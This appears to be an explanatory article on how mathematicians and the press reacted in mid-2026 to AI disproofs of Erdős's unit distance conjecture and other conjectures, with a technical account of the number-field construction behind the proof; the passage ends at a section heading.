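# How mathematicians and the press reacted to OpenAI's solution of an 80-year-old problem, July 2026

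## What was the 80-year-old problem, and what did OpenAI announce?

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a geometry question now called the unit distance problem. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed anywhere on a flat plane. Erdős guessed that the largest possible number grows barely faster than n, and for eighty years nobody could prove him right or wrong. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased AI models had proved him wrong.

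Mathematicians and journalists argued about the announcement all summer. OpenAI's proof became public in May 2026, but the alarmed reports came in July. Kowal (2026) wrote in *Sztuczna inteligencja rozwiązała problem matematyczny*, published by the Polish outlet chip.pl on 18 July, that scientists were now panicking.

### The question, and what would count as an answer

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* introduced the problem with nine dots. Nine dots in a line, spaced one unit apart, give eight pairs at distance one. A 3 by 3 grid does better. Each row holds two neighbouring pairs and so does each column, so three rows and three columns give 12. (Diagonal neighbours are about 1.41 units apart and do not count.)

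The maximum for nine points is 18 pairs, not 12, according to *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics. One way to reach 18 is to draw a triangle with sides one unit long and place a copy of it at each corner of a second such triangle, which sits at a slightly different angle. Each point is then one unit from four others: two in its own copy, and the matching corner in each of the other two copies. That makes 9 × 4 / 2 = 18 pairs. Exact maximums quickly become hard to find, and mathematicians know them only up to 21 points, where the maximum is 57.

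The main question is how the maximum grows as n becomes very large. A line of n points gives n − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2n. In both cases, doubling the number of points roughly doubles the number of pairs, so the number of pairs grows like n to the power 1. A small difference in this power, called the exponent, makes a large difference to the number of pairs when n is large. For a million points, n to the power 1 is a million, n^(4/3) is a hundred million and n^(3/2) is a billion.

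Erdős's guess was a conjecture, a statement that someone believes but has not proved. A proof is a chain of logical steps that covers every case, so checking examples, even billions of them, is never a proof. A problem is open until someone finds a proof that settles it. One counterexample is normally enough to show that a general statement is false. For example, the number 9 disproves the conjecture that every odd number above 1 is prime.

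The unit distance conjecture is harder to refute than that, because it concerns what happens as n grows without limit. A single drawing can't contradict it, even one with a million points and a great many unit distances, because the pattern might not continue for larger n. A counterexample has to be an infinite family of ever larger point sets in which the surplus over n never fades.

### What mathematicians knew before 2026

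Erdős (1913–1996) spent most of his career without a permanent post, travelling from one colleague to the next and writing papers with more than 500 of them. He handed out problems wherever he went. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin remembers sitting in on a session in Budapest where Erdős tossed out questions. Many were solved within minutes, and Erdős offered money for some of the others.

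The British mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's questions in early 2023 and put them on a website, expecting "that maybe nobody would use it", as he told Quanta Magazine (2026). The unit distance problem is number 90 there. Bloom traces its history in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), the companion paper to OpenAI's proof. Erdős returned to the problem many times. He offered $300 for an answer in 1982, and by 1995 he had raised the prize to $500, for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all of them were trivial questions nobody had tried.

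In 1946, Erdős showed how to get more unit distances from a square grid by rescaling it. In the ordinary grid, an inner point has only four others at distance 1, but it has twelve at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight that lie 3 steps one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid so that the old distance 5 becomes the new unit gives a large grid about 6n unit distances instead of 2n. Using the distance √1105 instead gives each inner point 32 partners, and so about 16n pairs.

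By picking distances with more and more of these coincidences as the grid grows, Erdős showed that the number of unit distances can reach n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a fixed positive number and "log log n" means taking the logarithm twice. This eventually exceeds 16n, or any other fixed multiple of n. The extra term in the exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, but extremely slowly. For a million points, log log n is about 2.6, and for 10^100 points it is only about 5.4.

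He conjectured that nobody could do essentially better. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, notes that Erdős stated this in two forms. The stronger was that the grid's formula is correct up to the value of the constant. The weaker was only that the exponent must approach 1, so any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, would eventually be too high. Disproving the weaker form also disproves the stronger one.

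Erdős also gave a short proof that the number is at most on the order of n^(3/2). All the points at distance one from a given point lie on a circle around it, and two such circles cross at most twice. At most two points can therefore be at distance one from both points in any pair, which limits a typical point to roughly the square root of n points at distance one. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the upper bound to the order of n^(4/3). Later mathematicians found simpler proofs of that bound and improved its constant factor, but nobody lowered the exponent.

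That left a wide gap, from just above n to n^(4/3), and most experts, with some reason, expected the true answer to be at the bottom of it. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the OpenAI paper that contains the proof, reviews work on other ways of measuring distance in the plane, in which the "circle" of points at distance one has a different shape. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that for most of these the number of unit distances is at most on the order of n log n, well within what Erdős predicted. But Pavel Valtr had constructed an unusual distance for which n^(4/3) is reached. Any proof of a smaller upper bound would therefore have to use a property specific to ordinary distance, and nobody had found one that worked.

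### The announcement of 20 May

OpenAI (2026) described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. It said the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a program around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced a proof for this one. Scientific American reported the day after the announcement that the discovery had come about two weeks earlier. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument.

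According to the proof paper, an AI system wrote the problem statement that the model received. The prompt required a complete proof or disproof of Erdős's bound, did not indicate which was likelier, and ruled out partial progress. Even slightly lowering the exponent 4/3 would not have counted, though OpenAI's researchers add that such a result would be a major advance. People at OpenAI started reading the model's answer closely only after an automated grader had rated it very probably correct.

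Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI's description of the solution as completely automated therefore fits the discovery of the proof, but not the paper that most readers have seen, which people edited, reorganised and supplied with references. The paper also reproduces the model's original answer word for word. That answer fills about three pages, although the model had first worked through hundreds, according to Scientific American.

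OpenAI privately showed the argument to a number of outside mathematicians before announcing it. Sellke and Sawhney asked one of them, the number theorist Daniel Litt, to check the proof because he knew the tools it used. Nine of the mathematicians wrote the companion paper, which came out with the announcement and contains their own shorter proof and their individual comments. They found the argument correct.

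OpenAI had embarrassed itself before. It once claimed solutions to ten other Erdős problems when its model had only found existing answers in other people's work, as Garland (2026) recalls in *An AI Breakthrough Just Solved An 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In November, Garland was still advising readers to stay sceptical of the new proof until experts had had time to test it. That advice was out of date, because *Beyond the Library* (2026) had already written the argument out in June in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step, taking only two older published results as given.

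### What the proof settled

The theorem is that, for some fixed number δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many values of n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Because δ stays fixed as n grows, both versions of Erdős's conjecture are false. The point sets come from algebraic number theory, a field that few people working on the problem knew well.

Exceptions for infinitely many n are enough to disprove Erdős's claim, because it covered every large n. Devlin told readers that the new bound holds for all sufficiently large numbers of points, which the May theorem does not establish. A result for every n followed soon afterwards, in a paper that MathWorld dates to 6 July and credits to Lee, Pohoata and Zhu.

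Any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture, and OpenAI's paper doesn't give a value for it. The nine mathematicians calculated one from their simplified proof and got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin then sharpened every step of the argument and raised the exponent to 1.014. Ignoring constants, n^1.014 is only about a fifth larger than n for a million points, and it takes roughly 10⁷¹ points to become ten times larger.

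The underlying question of how many unit-distance pairs there can be remains open. Mathematicians know for certain only that the right exponent lies between 1.014 and 4/3. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of the known bounds, also lists improvements that people posted in the days after the announcement, the highest about 1.036, but marks them as unverified. According to the same table, Sawin has shown that this type of construction cannot get past about 1.243 however well it is tuned, so it could not close the gap to 4/3 on its own.

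This is why the word "solved", used in many headlines, overstates the result. Scientific American opened by saying the conjecture "has at last been solved" but explained further down that the model had not shown its construction to be the best one. Garland's article has "Just Solved" in its headline but warns in the text that the problem is not yet solved. Kowal wrote that one of the most famous open problems had passed into history. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) was more careful, calling the result influential but not definitive.

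The headline writers had some excuse for calling the problem solved. Erdős offered his $500 for settling a yes-or-no question, whether his conjectured upper bound was true, and Bloom happily says that the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem. In its prompt, OpenAI also treated that question as the whole problem. On the broader question, the May 2026 result raised the lower bound but did not change the best proven upper bound, which dates from 1984. One week after the announcement, Senger (2026) released an unfinished attempt to lower that upper bound, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Senger had done most of the work between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck, and released it because so many people were suddenly interested.

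## Were mathematicians panicking in July 2026?

Most mathematicians who spoke to reporters did not seem to be panicking. Many were worried, a few described distress, and a good number were excited. The claim of panic comes from one headline, which the article beneath it doesn't support.

### What chip.pl and its neighbours reported

According to Kowal's headline, AI has solved a problem that scientists struggled with for 80 years, and "now they are panicking hard" (translated). The word "panic" does not appear again in the three-minute article. It correctly dates the breakthrough to May, credits it to "a certain team", and names OpenAI only in the source line at the end.

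The text comes closest to describing panic in a paragraph on mathematicians who did not welcome the news. Kowal writes that some of them fear people will lose the main role in discovering theorems. Kowal also lists open questions: how to assess such results, whom to name as author, how to train future mathematicians, and whether researchers will end up designing AI systems instead of solving problems themselves. Kowal sympathises with the doubters but names none of them.

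The article names two living mathematicians, and neither is panicking. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had reviewed the proof, says that AI is already changing how mathematicians do research and that the Erdős result is the most spectacular example so far. Thomas Chen of the University of Texas at Austin takes the moderate view that AI could become a very valuable tool, though mathematicians still have to work out its proper place. Chen thinks it should help mathematicians look for new ideas rather than replace them, much as computers once took over complicated calculations.

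Other outlets in the region had run the same story in milder words. On the morning of 17 July, Kranjčević (2026), in *Veštačka inteligencija rešila NAUČNU ENIGMU staru 80 godina*, wrote on the Serbian site Telegraf.rs that mathematicians "are not happy". The article's summary line also declared the problem finally closed, although it is still open. The next day, a few hours before Kowal's article, the Bosnian daily Oslobođenje published *Zagonetka stara osam desetljeća riješena, ali matematičari upozoravaju na opasnost AI-ja* (2026), with a headline about mathematicians warning of the danger of AI. Both outlets filed the story under curiosities. In two days, headlines about a proof that had been public for two months went from describing mathematicians as unhappy, to warning, to panicking hard.

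The Bosnian article also quotes Alon and Chen, but there Chen is the alarmed one. The main concern in the article is the "black box" problem, that neither the users of an AI model nor its makers can fully explain how it reaches an answer. Chen warns against using systems that people don't fully understand, and says the issue touches the foundation of what mathematics ought to be as a human activity. Chen adds that the answers to harder problems are often unreliable without human analysis and intuition.

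Thomas Chen knows more about AI than most mathematicians. Chen's faculty page at the University of Texas at Austin lists research on the mathematical foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, and on interpretability, which is roughly the problem of working out what a trained network is doing.

But the black box worry applies better to how the model found the unit distance proof than to the proof itself. Nobody can fully explain how the model came up with its idea, but the proof is ordinary written mathematics, and people checked it line by line before OpenAI announced it. Oslobođenje contrasts modern AI with older computer proofs, in which scientists could follow the algorithm and check each step. That contrast is misleading here because people could check every step of this proof too.

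Chen's views in the two articles are compatible, since someone can want AI as a helper and also object to relying on a helper that nobody understands. But Chen would seem a calm moderate to someone who read only the Polish article and a critic to someone who read only the Bosnian one.

It is unclear where the two mathematicians originally made these comments. The overlap suggests that both articles drew on an earlier one, perhaps in English, but no such article has turned up. Kowal lists only OpenAI's proof paper as a source, which is a geometry paper rather than an interview, and Oslobođenje lists no sources. Alon made a similar remark in English that month in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, but about a different problem, and Chen does not appear in that article. The reported comments may have passed through a translator and more than one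 editor, so their exact wording deserves little weight.

### Why a May result was news in July

Kowal gives no reason for writing about the proof in July, but the most likely one is that AI and mathematics were back in the news. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes two months in which people slowly absorbed the May announcement, followed by a new breakthrough on 10 July.

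GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had arrived at separately in the 1970s. Scientific American reports that OpenAI timed the proof to coincide with the model's full public release. A graph here is a set of dots joined by lines, and a loop is a route along the lines that ends where it started. The conjecture is that in almost any graph, one can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

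A cube is an easy case, with its corners as the dots and its edges as the lines. Each edge borders two faces, so each line is in two of the loops around the six faces. A similar method works for any graph that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. The difficulty is with graphs that can't be drawn this way. The conjecture excludes only graphs in which one line is the only link between two parts, because a loop that crossed that line would have no way back.

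Mathematicians had proved this for various special kinds of graph but never in general. The AI proof covers every graph the conjecture applies to and needs at most eight "loops", each of which must be a bundle of several ordinary loops. For example, if 20 dots are each joined to all the others, each dot has 19 lines, and covering them twice means covering 38. An ordinary loop covers two lines at each dot it visits, so eight of them would cover at most 16.

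Alon found the proof surprisingly short. It contained few new ideas, and mostly combined methods people had already tried and took them a little further. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspects that a reputation for difficulty can keep a problem unsolved, because experts and students spend less time on it. Sutherland expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. This account makes the breakthrough seem fairly modest, and is hard to reconcile with panic.

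OpenAI also released the prompt, which included instructions to share the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before considering giving up. Nobody outside the company could use the model from May. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, so mathematicians could now try it on their own problems, which may have made the July result feel more relevant to their own work.

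The month's second big result came on Sunday 19 July, the day after Kowal's article, so it can't explain the headline, but it did shape later coverage. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* recounts that Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works for the AI company Anthropic, posted on X during the World Cup final that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He thanked a friend called "fable" for working during the match. The friend was Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

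Ott-Heinrich Keller set out the conjecture in 1939. It is about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). This rule is reversible because, if the outputs are a and b, the inputs must have been a − b² and b.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a point, with a minus sign if it also flips space, as a mirror does. In the example, it equals 1 everywhere. If the determinant at a point isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it is reversible near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also a polynomial map.

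Alpöge's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse, according to Roytburg's Fortune article *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026). A single example is enough here, unlike in the unit distance problem. The counterexample took 216 characters, and checking it only requires computing the determinant and plugging in the three points. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Roytburg that a Lean check was already done when he woke up the next morning.

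The Jacobian conjecture was also more famous than the cycle double cover conjecture. The mathematician Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century. Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* reproduces a news report in which experts call it the most difficult problem AI had yet solved. Alpöge's post had more than 20 million views within two days.

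New results are probably only part of the explanation, because the press also returns to old ones when nothing new has happened. Garland's "Just Solved" article appeared on 3 November, more than five months after the proof. The page's data list the source of the idea as "SEO Keyword Tools", meaning software that shows editors what people are searching for online. There is no sign that Kowal or Kranjčević worked this way. But if the July breakthroughs sent people searching for news of AI and mathematics, an article about the May proof would have found readers too. The International Congress of Mathematicians, which meets every four years, was also about to open in Philadelphia.

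### How other outlets described the mood

Elsewhere in the press, too, the strongest words about the mood were mostly the journalists' own. The mathematicians they quoted tended to be milder.

Some of the coverage showed no fear. Scientific American treated the May proof as a record for AI. Its July article on the cycle double cover conjecture playfully compared prompting a chatbot to a schoolteacher's mix of praise and stern directions. In *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians*, Lee (2026) used "shocked" to mean surprised at how good the result was, and immediately quoted Daniel Litt on how interesting it was.

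*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (Physics World, 29 May 2026) reported "uproar and interest". The article gives clear examples of the interest. Arul Shankar, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, credits the models with "original ingenious ideas", in a quotation from OpenAI's own announcement. François Charton, an engineer at a start-up that applies AI to mathematics, sees AI as the latest in a line of tools that began with the abacus.

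There is less uproar. David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about mathematics, objects that people gain little insight from proofs that only a machine can read. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, says that AI does much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others, and that as of May it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. Both are critical, but neither comes across as frightened.

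By June, reporters had turned to what mathematicians wanted to do about the proof. In *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Science News), Hulick (2026) presented the proof as correct but as a challenge to the field's norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

The Washington Post went further. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, asked whether AI means "it's over". The line under the headline spoke of an "existential threat", and the article had mathematicians "arguing for the soul of their profession". The people in it were calmer than that. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, expected the job to change and not to vanish. Martin Hairer, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that of course everybody was impressed, but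 that checking AI's work takes a lot of effort. Even Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the models lack a sense of why they are solving a problem and have no broader agenda. (Johnson notes that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

Johnson also reported that, while others were supposedly fearing for their field, about 30 mathematicians had met at Harvard to grade an exam for AI. The project, called First Proof, used ten research problems that people had solved but never published, so the models could not look up the answers. Four AI systems took part, and between them they solved seven of the problems. Lauren Williams, a Harvard professor on the team, corrected the misconception that mathematicians spend their time pulling conjectures from a box and trying to prove them, explaining that they also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

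The Fortune article of 21 July comes closest to quoting a frightened mathematician. In it, Roytburg describes a "now familiar mixture of dread and amazement", and the two mathematicians Roytburg interviewed differed in mood. Buzzard was enthusiastic: "I think it's a great time to be alive, personally." Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago called the moment "a very rapid and very unsettling change", especially for junior mathematicians. Those are serious words, and Roytburg did not have to exaggerate them for the headline. But Mathew had a part in the result, because he had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge.

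Roytburg's prose is more dramatic than either interview. He writes that AI is reaching places "where the human mind can't follow", but the counterexample fit in a single tweet, and people had verified it overnight. Mathew and Blumberg, another commentator on the result, expressed disappointment more than dread. Mathew complained that anyone could confirm that the example works, but nobody could yet explain why. Blumberg similarly objected in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that people want to learn something from an answer and not merely have it.

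### What mathematicians said in Philadelphia

The best evidence on the mood that month comes from Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Its reporter went to the congress in Philadelphia and asked more than 20 mathematicians, from prize-winning professors to students about to start graduate school, how they felt about AI. Many were optimistic about what it would do for their own work, at least in the near future, which surprised the reporter. A fair number had already found it useful in limited ways.

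The mathematicians most often used AI to find their way around unfamiliar mathematics. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, said the old method was to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. AI now points him to the part he needs. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, with special properties his research needed. He thought it would have been very hard to find otherwise, even with a computer program. It was only one part of a larger project.

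Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said this sort of use doesn't frighten people because mathematicians feel less threatened by AI as a powerful search engine than by AI that proves theorems itself. Even Neckrasov, who pays $200 a month for AI and used it more aggressively than anyone else the reporter met, starts with his own picture of a project and has the AI fill in the details.

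Many of the optimists were in effect repeating an old argument that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had made in a 2014 book. He wrote that whenever computers take over some part of research, mathematicians stop calling it mathematics and move on to something harder, "like action heroes outracing a fireball". Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected this to continue. Jacob Tsimerman, who had won one at the same congress, did not, and announced at the winners' press conference on 23 July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He was plainly alarmed enough about AI to change jobs, but he calmly explained his reasons and used the publicity to steer others into the same work.

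Some of the distress in the headlines was real. The British mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw a GPT-5.6 model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the solutions but found the experience "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. His larger fear was for mathematical culture as a whole.

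Some mathematicians had their worst weeks a year before the headline about panic, over much weaker models. In Physics Today's interview *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*, the number theorist remembers being depressed in June and July 2025 and asking himself what future he had in science. He had found that a ChatGPT model could discuss research in his own fields at a level that a beginning graduate student would need months to reach. As the interview's title suggests, he then went to work on AI models.

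More than 20 interviews are far better evidence than two quotations of unknown origin, but they are a poor basis for judging a whole profession. The reporter did not choose the interviewees at random and gives no numbers for "many" and "a fair number". If the sample is biased, the people in it are probably calmer than mathematicians as a whole. Those who travel to the most prestigious congress in their field are likely to have more secure careers than those who stay at home, and Avigad said that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. People who dread a subject may also not want to discuss it with a journalist.

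The optimism was also limited to the near term. The reporter's impression was that mathematics would keep its basic structure if AI stopped improving immediately, but that AI was unlikely to stop improving. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI complained that mathematicians tend to judge AI by what it can do now and not by where it is heading. The interviews in Philadelphia took place just before 1 August, when, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

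It is unclear whether anyone surveyed mathematicians that summer to find out how common the fear was. Understanding AI, Kowal, Roytburg and Physics World don't cite a survey. The closest thing to a head count is the number of signatures on the Leiden Declaration, a June statement on AI and mathematics, which more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by the time The Decoder wrote about it. But the signatures don't measure fear, because the declaration is a list of recommendations that could appeal both to people frightened of AI and to people who use it every day and want clearer rules.

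## How does the counterexample work?

The counterexample applies the arithmetic behind Erdős's grid to much larger number systems, in which every point has many coordinates instead of two, and then projects the points onto the plane. The hard part is finding systems in which the number of equal distances grows fast enough as the number of points increases.

### Why the grid has so many equal distances

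In Erdős's grid, an inner point has 12 others at distance 5 and 32 others at distance √1105, and factoring explains both counts. Mathematicians write the point x steps across and y steps up from the centre as x + yi, where i is a square root of −1, and call such points Gaussian integers. Multiplying x + yi by its mirror image x − yi gives x² + y², the square of the point's distance from the centre. So the points at distance 5 correspond to the ways to write 25 as a Gaussian integer times its mirror image.

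The number 5 is not prime in this system, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). So 25 has four factors, two of each kind. The number x + yi is the product of two of them, and its mirror image is the product of the other two. This gives three choices for x + yi: (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5, and (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i. Quarter turns of the grid produce four points from each choice, for a total of 12. For 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, each of the three primes splits into a pair of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, and quarter turns bring the total to 32 points.

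Dividing by 5 rescales the grid and turns 3 + 4i into (3 + 4i)/5, a point at distance 1 from the centre. This number equals (2 + i)/(2 − i), which is 2 + i divided by its mirror image. Any number divided by its mirror image has size 1, and OpenAI's proof makes all its unit distances this way.

Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits into such a pair, and each extra prime doubles the number of partners. A product of k such primes gives 4 × 2^k points at the same distance, according to *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a note on a University of Maryland website. But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger.

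The mathematician Terence Tao worked out this trade-off in early July in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. If all the primes are about the size of some number T, each doubling of the partners multiplies the number of points by about T. A typical point then has roughly n^(log 2/log T) partners, so the exponent for the number of pairs is about 1 + log 2/log T. Only finitely many primes lie below any limit, so T has to grow with n, and the exponent falls towards 1. It would stay at about 1.15 if there were endlessly many primes near 101. Reusing one prime doesn't help much, since 5^k gives only 4(k + 1) partners.

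### Getting more factors out of the same prime

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Among the Gaussian integers, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i). With √5, it is also (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5), and with √17 it is (13 + 2√17)(13 − 2√17). The number 101 breaks into four prime factors in a system that contains both i and √5, and into thousands in a suitable larger system, so one ordinary prime can take the place of many.

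These systems are number fields. A number field consists of all the numbers one can make from fractions and a few chosen roots, such as i and √5, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. With i and √5 the degree is 4, because each number has the form a + bi + c√5 + di√5, where a, b, c and d are fractions. Each field also has its own whole numbers, which serve the same purpose as the Gaussian integers in the grid.

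The whole numbers of a large field crowd together too closely to plot directly. For example, 9 − 4√5 is only about 0.056, and its powers are smaller still. Replacing √5 with −√5 gives each number a second coordinate, which separates them. The number 9 − 4√5 becomes the point (0.056, 17.94), far from the origin. The two coordinates of any nonzero a + b√5 multiply to a² − 5b², a nonzero ordinary whole number, so they can't both be smaller than 1 in size. The points now form a lattice, a regularly repeating pattern like the square grid but possibly in more dimensions.

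OpenAI's proof uses fields of degree 2f and gives each number f complex coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane. It takes the lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most some bound R, and keeps only the first coordinate of each. Different lattice points give different points in the plane, because the first coordinate is the number itself.

A cube can be drawn flat on paper with all 12 edges one unit long, which gives 8 points and 12 unit distances. A cube in d dimensions can be drawn flat in the same way. It has n = 2^d corners, each with d neighbours, so the drawing has about half of n log₂ n unit distances, which outgrows any fixed multiple of n. But each point still has only log₂ n neighbours. For that number to grow like a power of n, the number of available unit steps has to grow exponentially with the dimension.

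Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the model's reasoning that leads to this idea. It builds on the observation that the best point sets can always be made of algebraic numbers, perhaps of enormous degree. According to the passage, the degree might be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance, so number fields "deserve a closer look".

### From unit steps to unit distances

The companion paper builds its proof around two lemmas, or auxiliary results, one of which is geometric. Suppose the lattice contains at least u^f vectors whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. If one of these vectors is added to a lattice point with no coordinate larger than R − 1, no coordinate grows by more than 1, so the new point is still inside the window. The first coordinate moves by exactly 1, so after flattening, the starting point has at least u^f partners at distance one.

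Two other quantities describe the lattice. A number δ, at most 1, guarantees that every nonzero lattice vector has some coordinate of size at least δ, so the points can't crowd together. Another number, v, guarantees that they are not too sparse: the volume of space per lattice point is at most (vδ²)^f. Writing ν(P) for the number of unit-distance pairs in the flattened set P, the lemma states that for every R ≥ 2 one can shift the lattice so that

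2ν(P) ≥ (uπR² / 4vδ²)^f and |P| ≤ (9R² / δ²)^f.

The left bound multiplies the u^f steps by the average number of lattice points in the slightly smaller window. The right bound comes from a packing argument. Small regions of radius δ/2 around the points do not overlap, so only a limited number can fit.

If u is larger than 36v/π, the bracket on the left is larger than the bracket on the right. Both are raised to the power f, so the ratio of their logarithms is above 1 and does not depend on f. Increasing f therefore gives ever larger point sets with the same surplus in the exponent, which the grid could not provide.

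The steps need size 1 in every coordinate because a step that is short in the first coordinate but huge in another would leave the window. The proof starts with a field L whose coordinates are all real numbers and adds i. The result is a CM field, in which a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. For example, (√5 + 2i)/3 has size 1 because 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, and its other coordinate also has size 1 because replacing √5 with −√5 doesn't change that sum.

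### Finding enough steps

The other lemma gives the steps by choosing factors, as in the grid, but its proof must also handle large number systems, which often lack unique factorisation. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down further.

Mathematicians restored unique factorization in the nineteenth century by factoring ideals into prime ideals instead of factoring numbers. The simplest kind of ideal is the set of all multiples of one number, but some ideals don't have this form. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by some number of the field gives the other. The class number, h, is the number of classes. It is 1 for the Gaussian integers, where every ideal is the set of multiples of one number, and 2 for the system with √−5.

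Now take s pairs of prime ideals, each an ideal and its mirror image, and choose a power k. For each pair, decide how many of the k factors come from the ideal, with the rest coming from its mirror image. There are k + 1 ways to do that, just as there were three ways to share out the factors of 25. Combining the choices for all s pairs gives (k + 1)^s ideals.

These ideals fall into at most h classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least (k + 1)^s/h of them. If we divide every ideal in that class by a fixed one, each quotient comes from a number α of the field, and α divided by its mirror image has size 1. Different ideals give different numbers of size 1, so the field has at least (k + 1)^s/h of them. For the Gaussian integers, where h = 1, the lemma recovers Erdős's grid.

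The count is far better in a large field. An ordinary prime splits completely if it breaks into as many factors as the degree allows, and then s equals f. This means k + 1 is multiplied by itself f times, whereas raising k in the grid added only a few partners. However, h might grow fast enough to cancel the gain, which would ruin the argument.

### What the Golod–Shafarevich theorem contributes

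The discriminant of a field is a whole number that controls both h and the spacing of the lattice. Its absolute value measures how much room the field's whole numbers take up. Raising that value to the power 1/degree gives the root discriminant, which makes fields of different degrees comparable. The Gaussian integers have discriminant −4 and root discriminant 2. If the root discriminant stays below a fixed limit as the degree grows, then h is at most a fixed number to the power f, and a large enough k is enough to overcome this bound.

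Keeping the root discriminant below a limit is difficult. The easiest way to build large fields is to keep adding square roots of new primes, but each new prime increases it. Only primes that ramify contribute, meaning those with a repeated factor in the new field, as in 5 = √5 × √5. The proof therefore needs fields of unlimited degree in which only the same few primes ramify.

Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that such endless towers of fields exist. Their argument uses the group formed by the symmetries of all the permitted fields together. This group has d generators, the basic symmetries that produce all the others, and r relations, the rules saying which combinations cancel out. A group of the type that occurs here must be infinite if it has few enough relations, specifically if r ≤ d²/4, and the tower then never stops. Requiring a chosen prime to split completely at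 every level adds only one relation, so the inequality usually still holds.

Number theorists had used all these parts before. Alon and colleagues trace the pigeonhole step to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who used a version suggested by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan to study class groups. Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one number from it, while the unit distance proof needs exponentially many. Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from infinite towers in the 1980s, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had made towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Mathematicians had also counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed CM field. The new step was letting the degree of the field go to infinity while counting them.

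### A worked example

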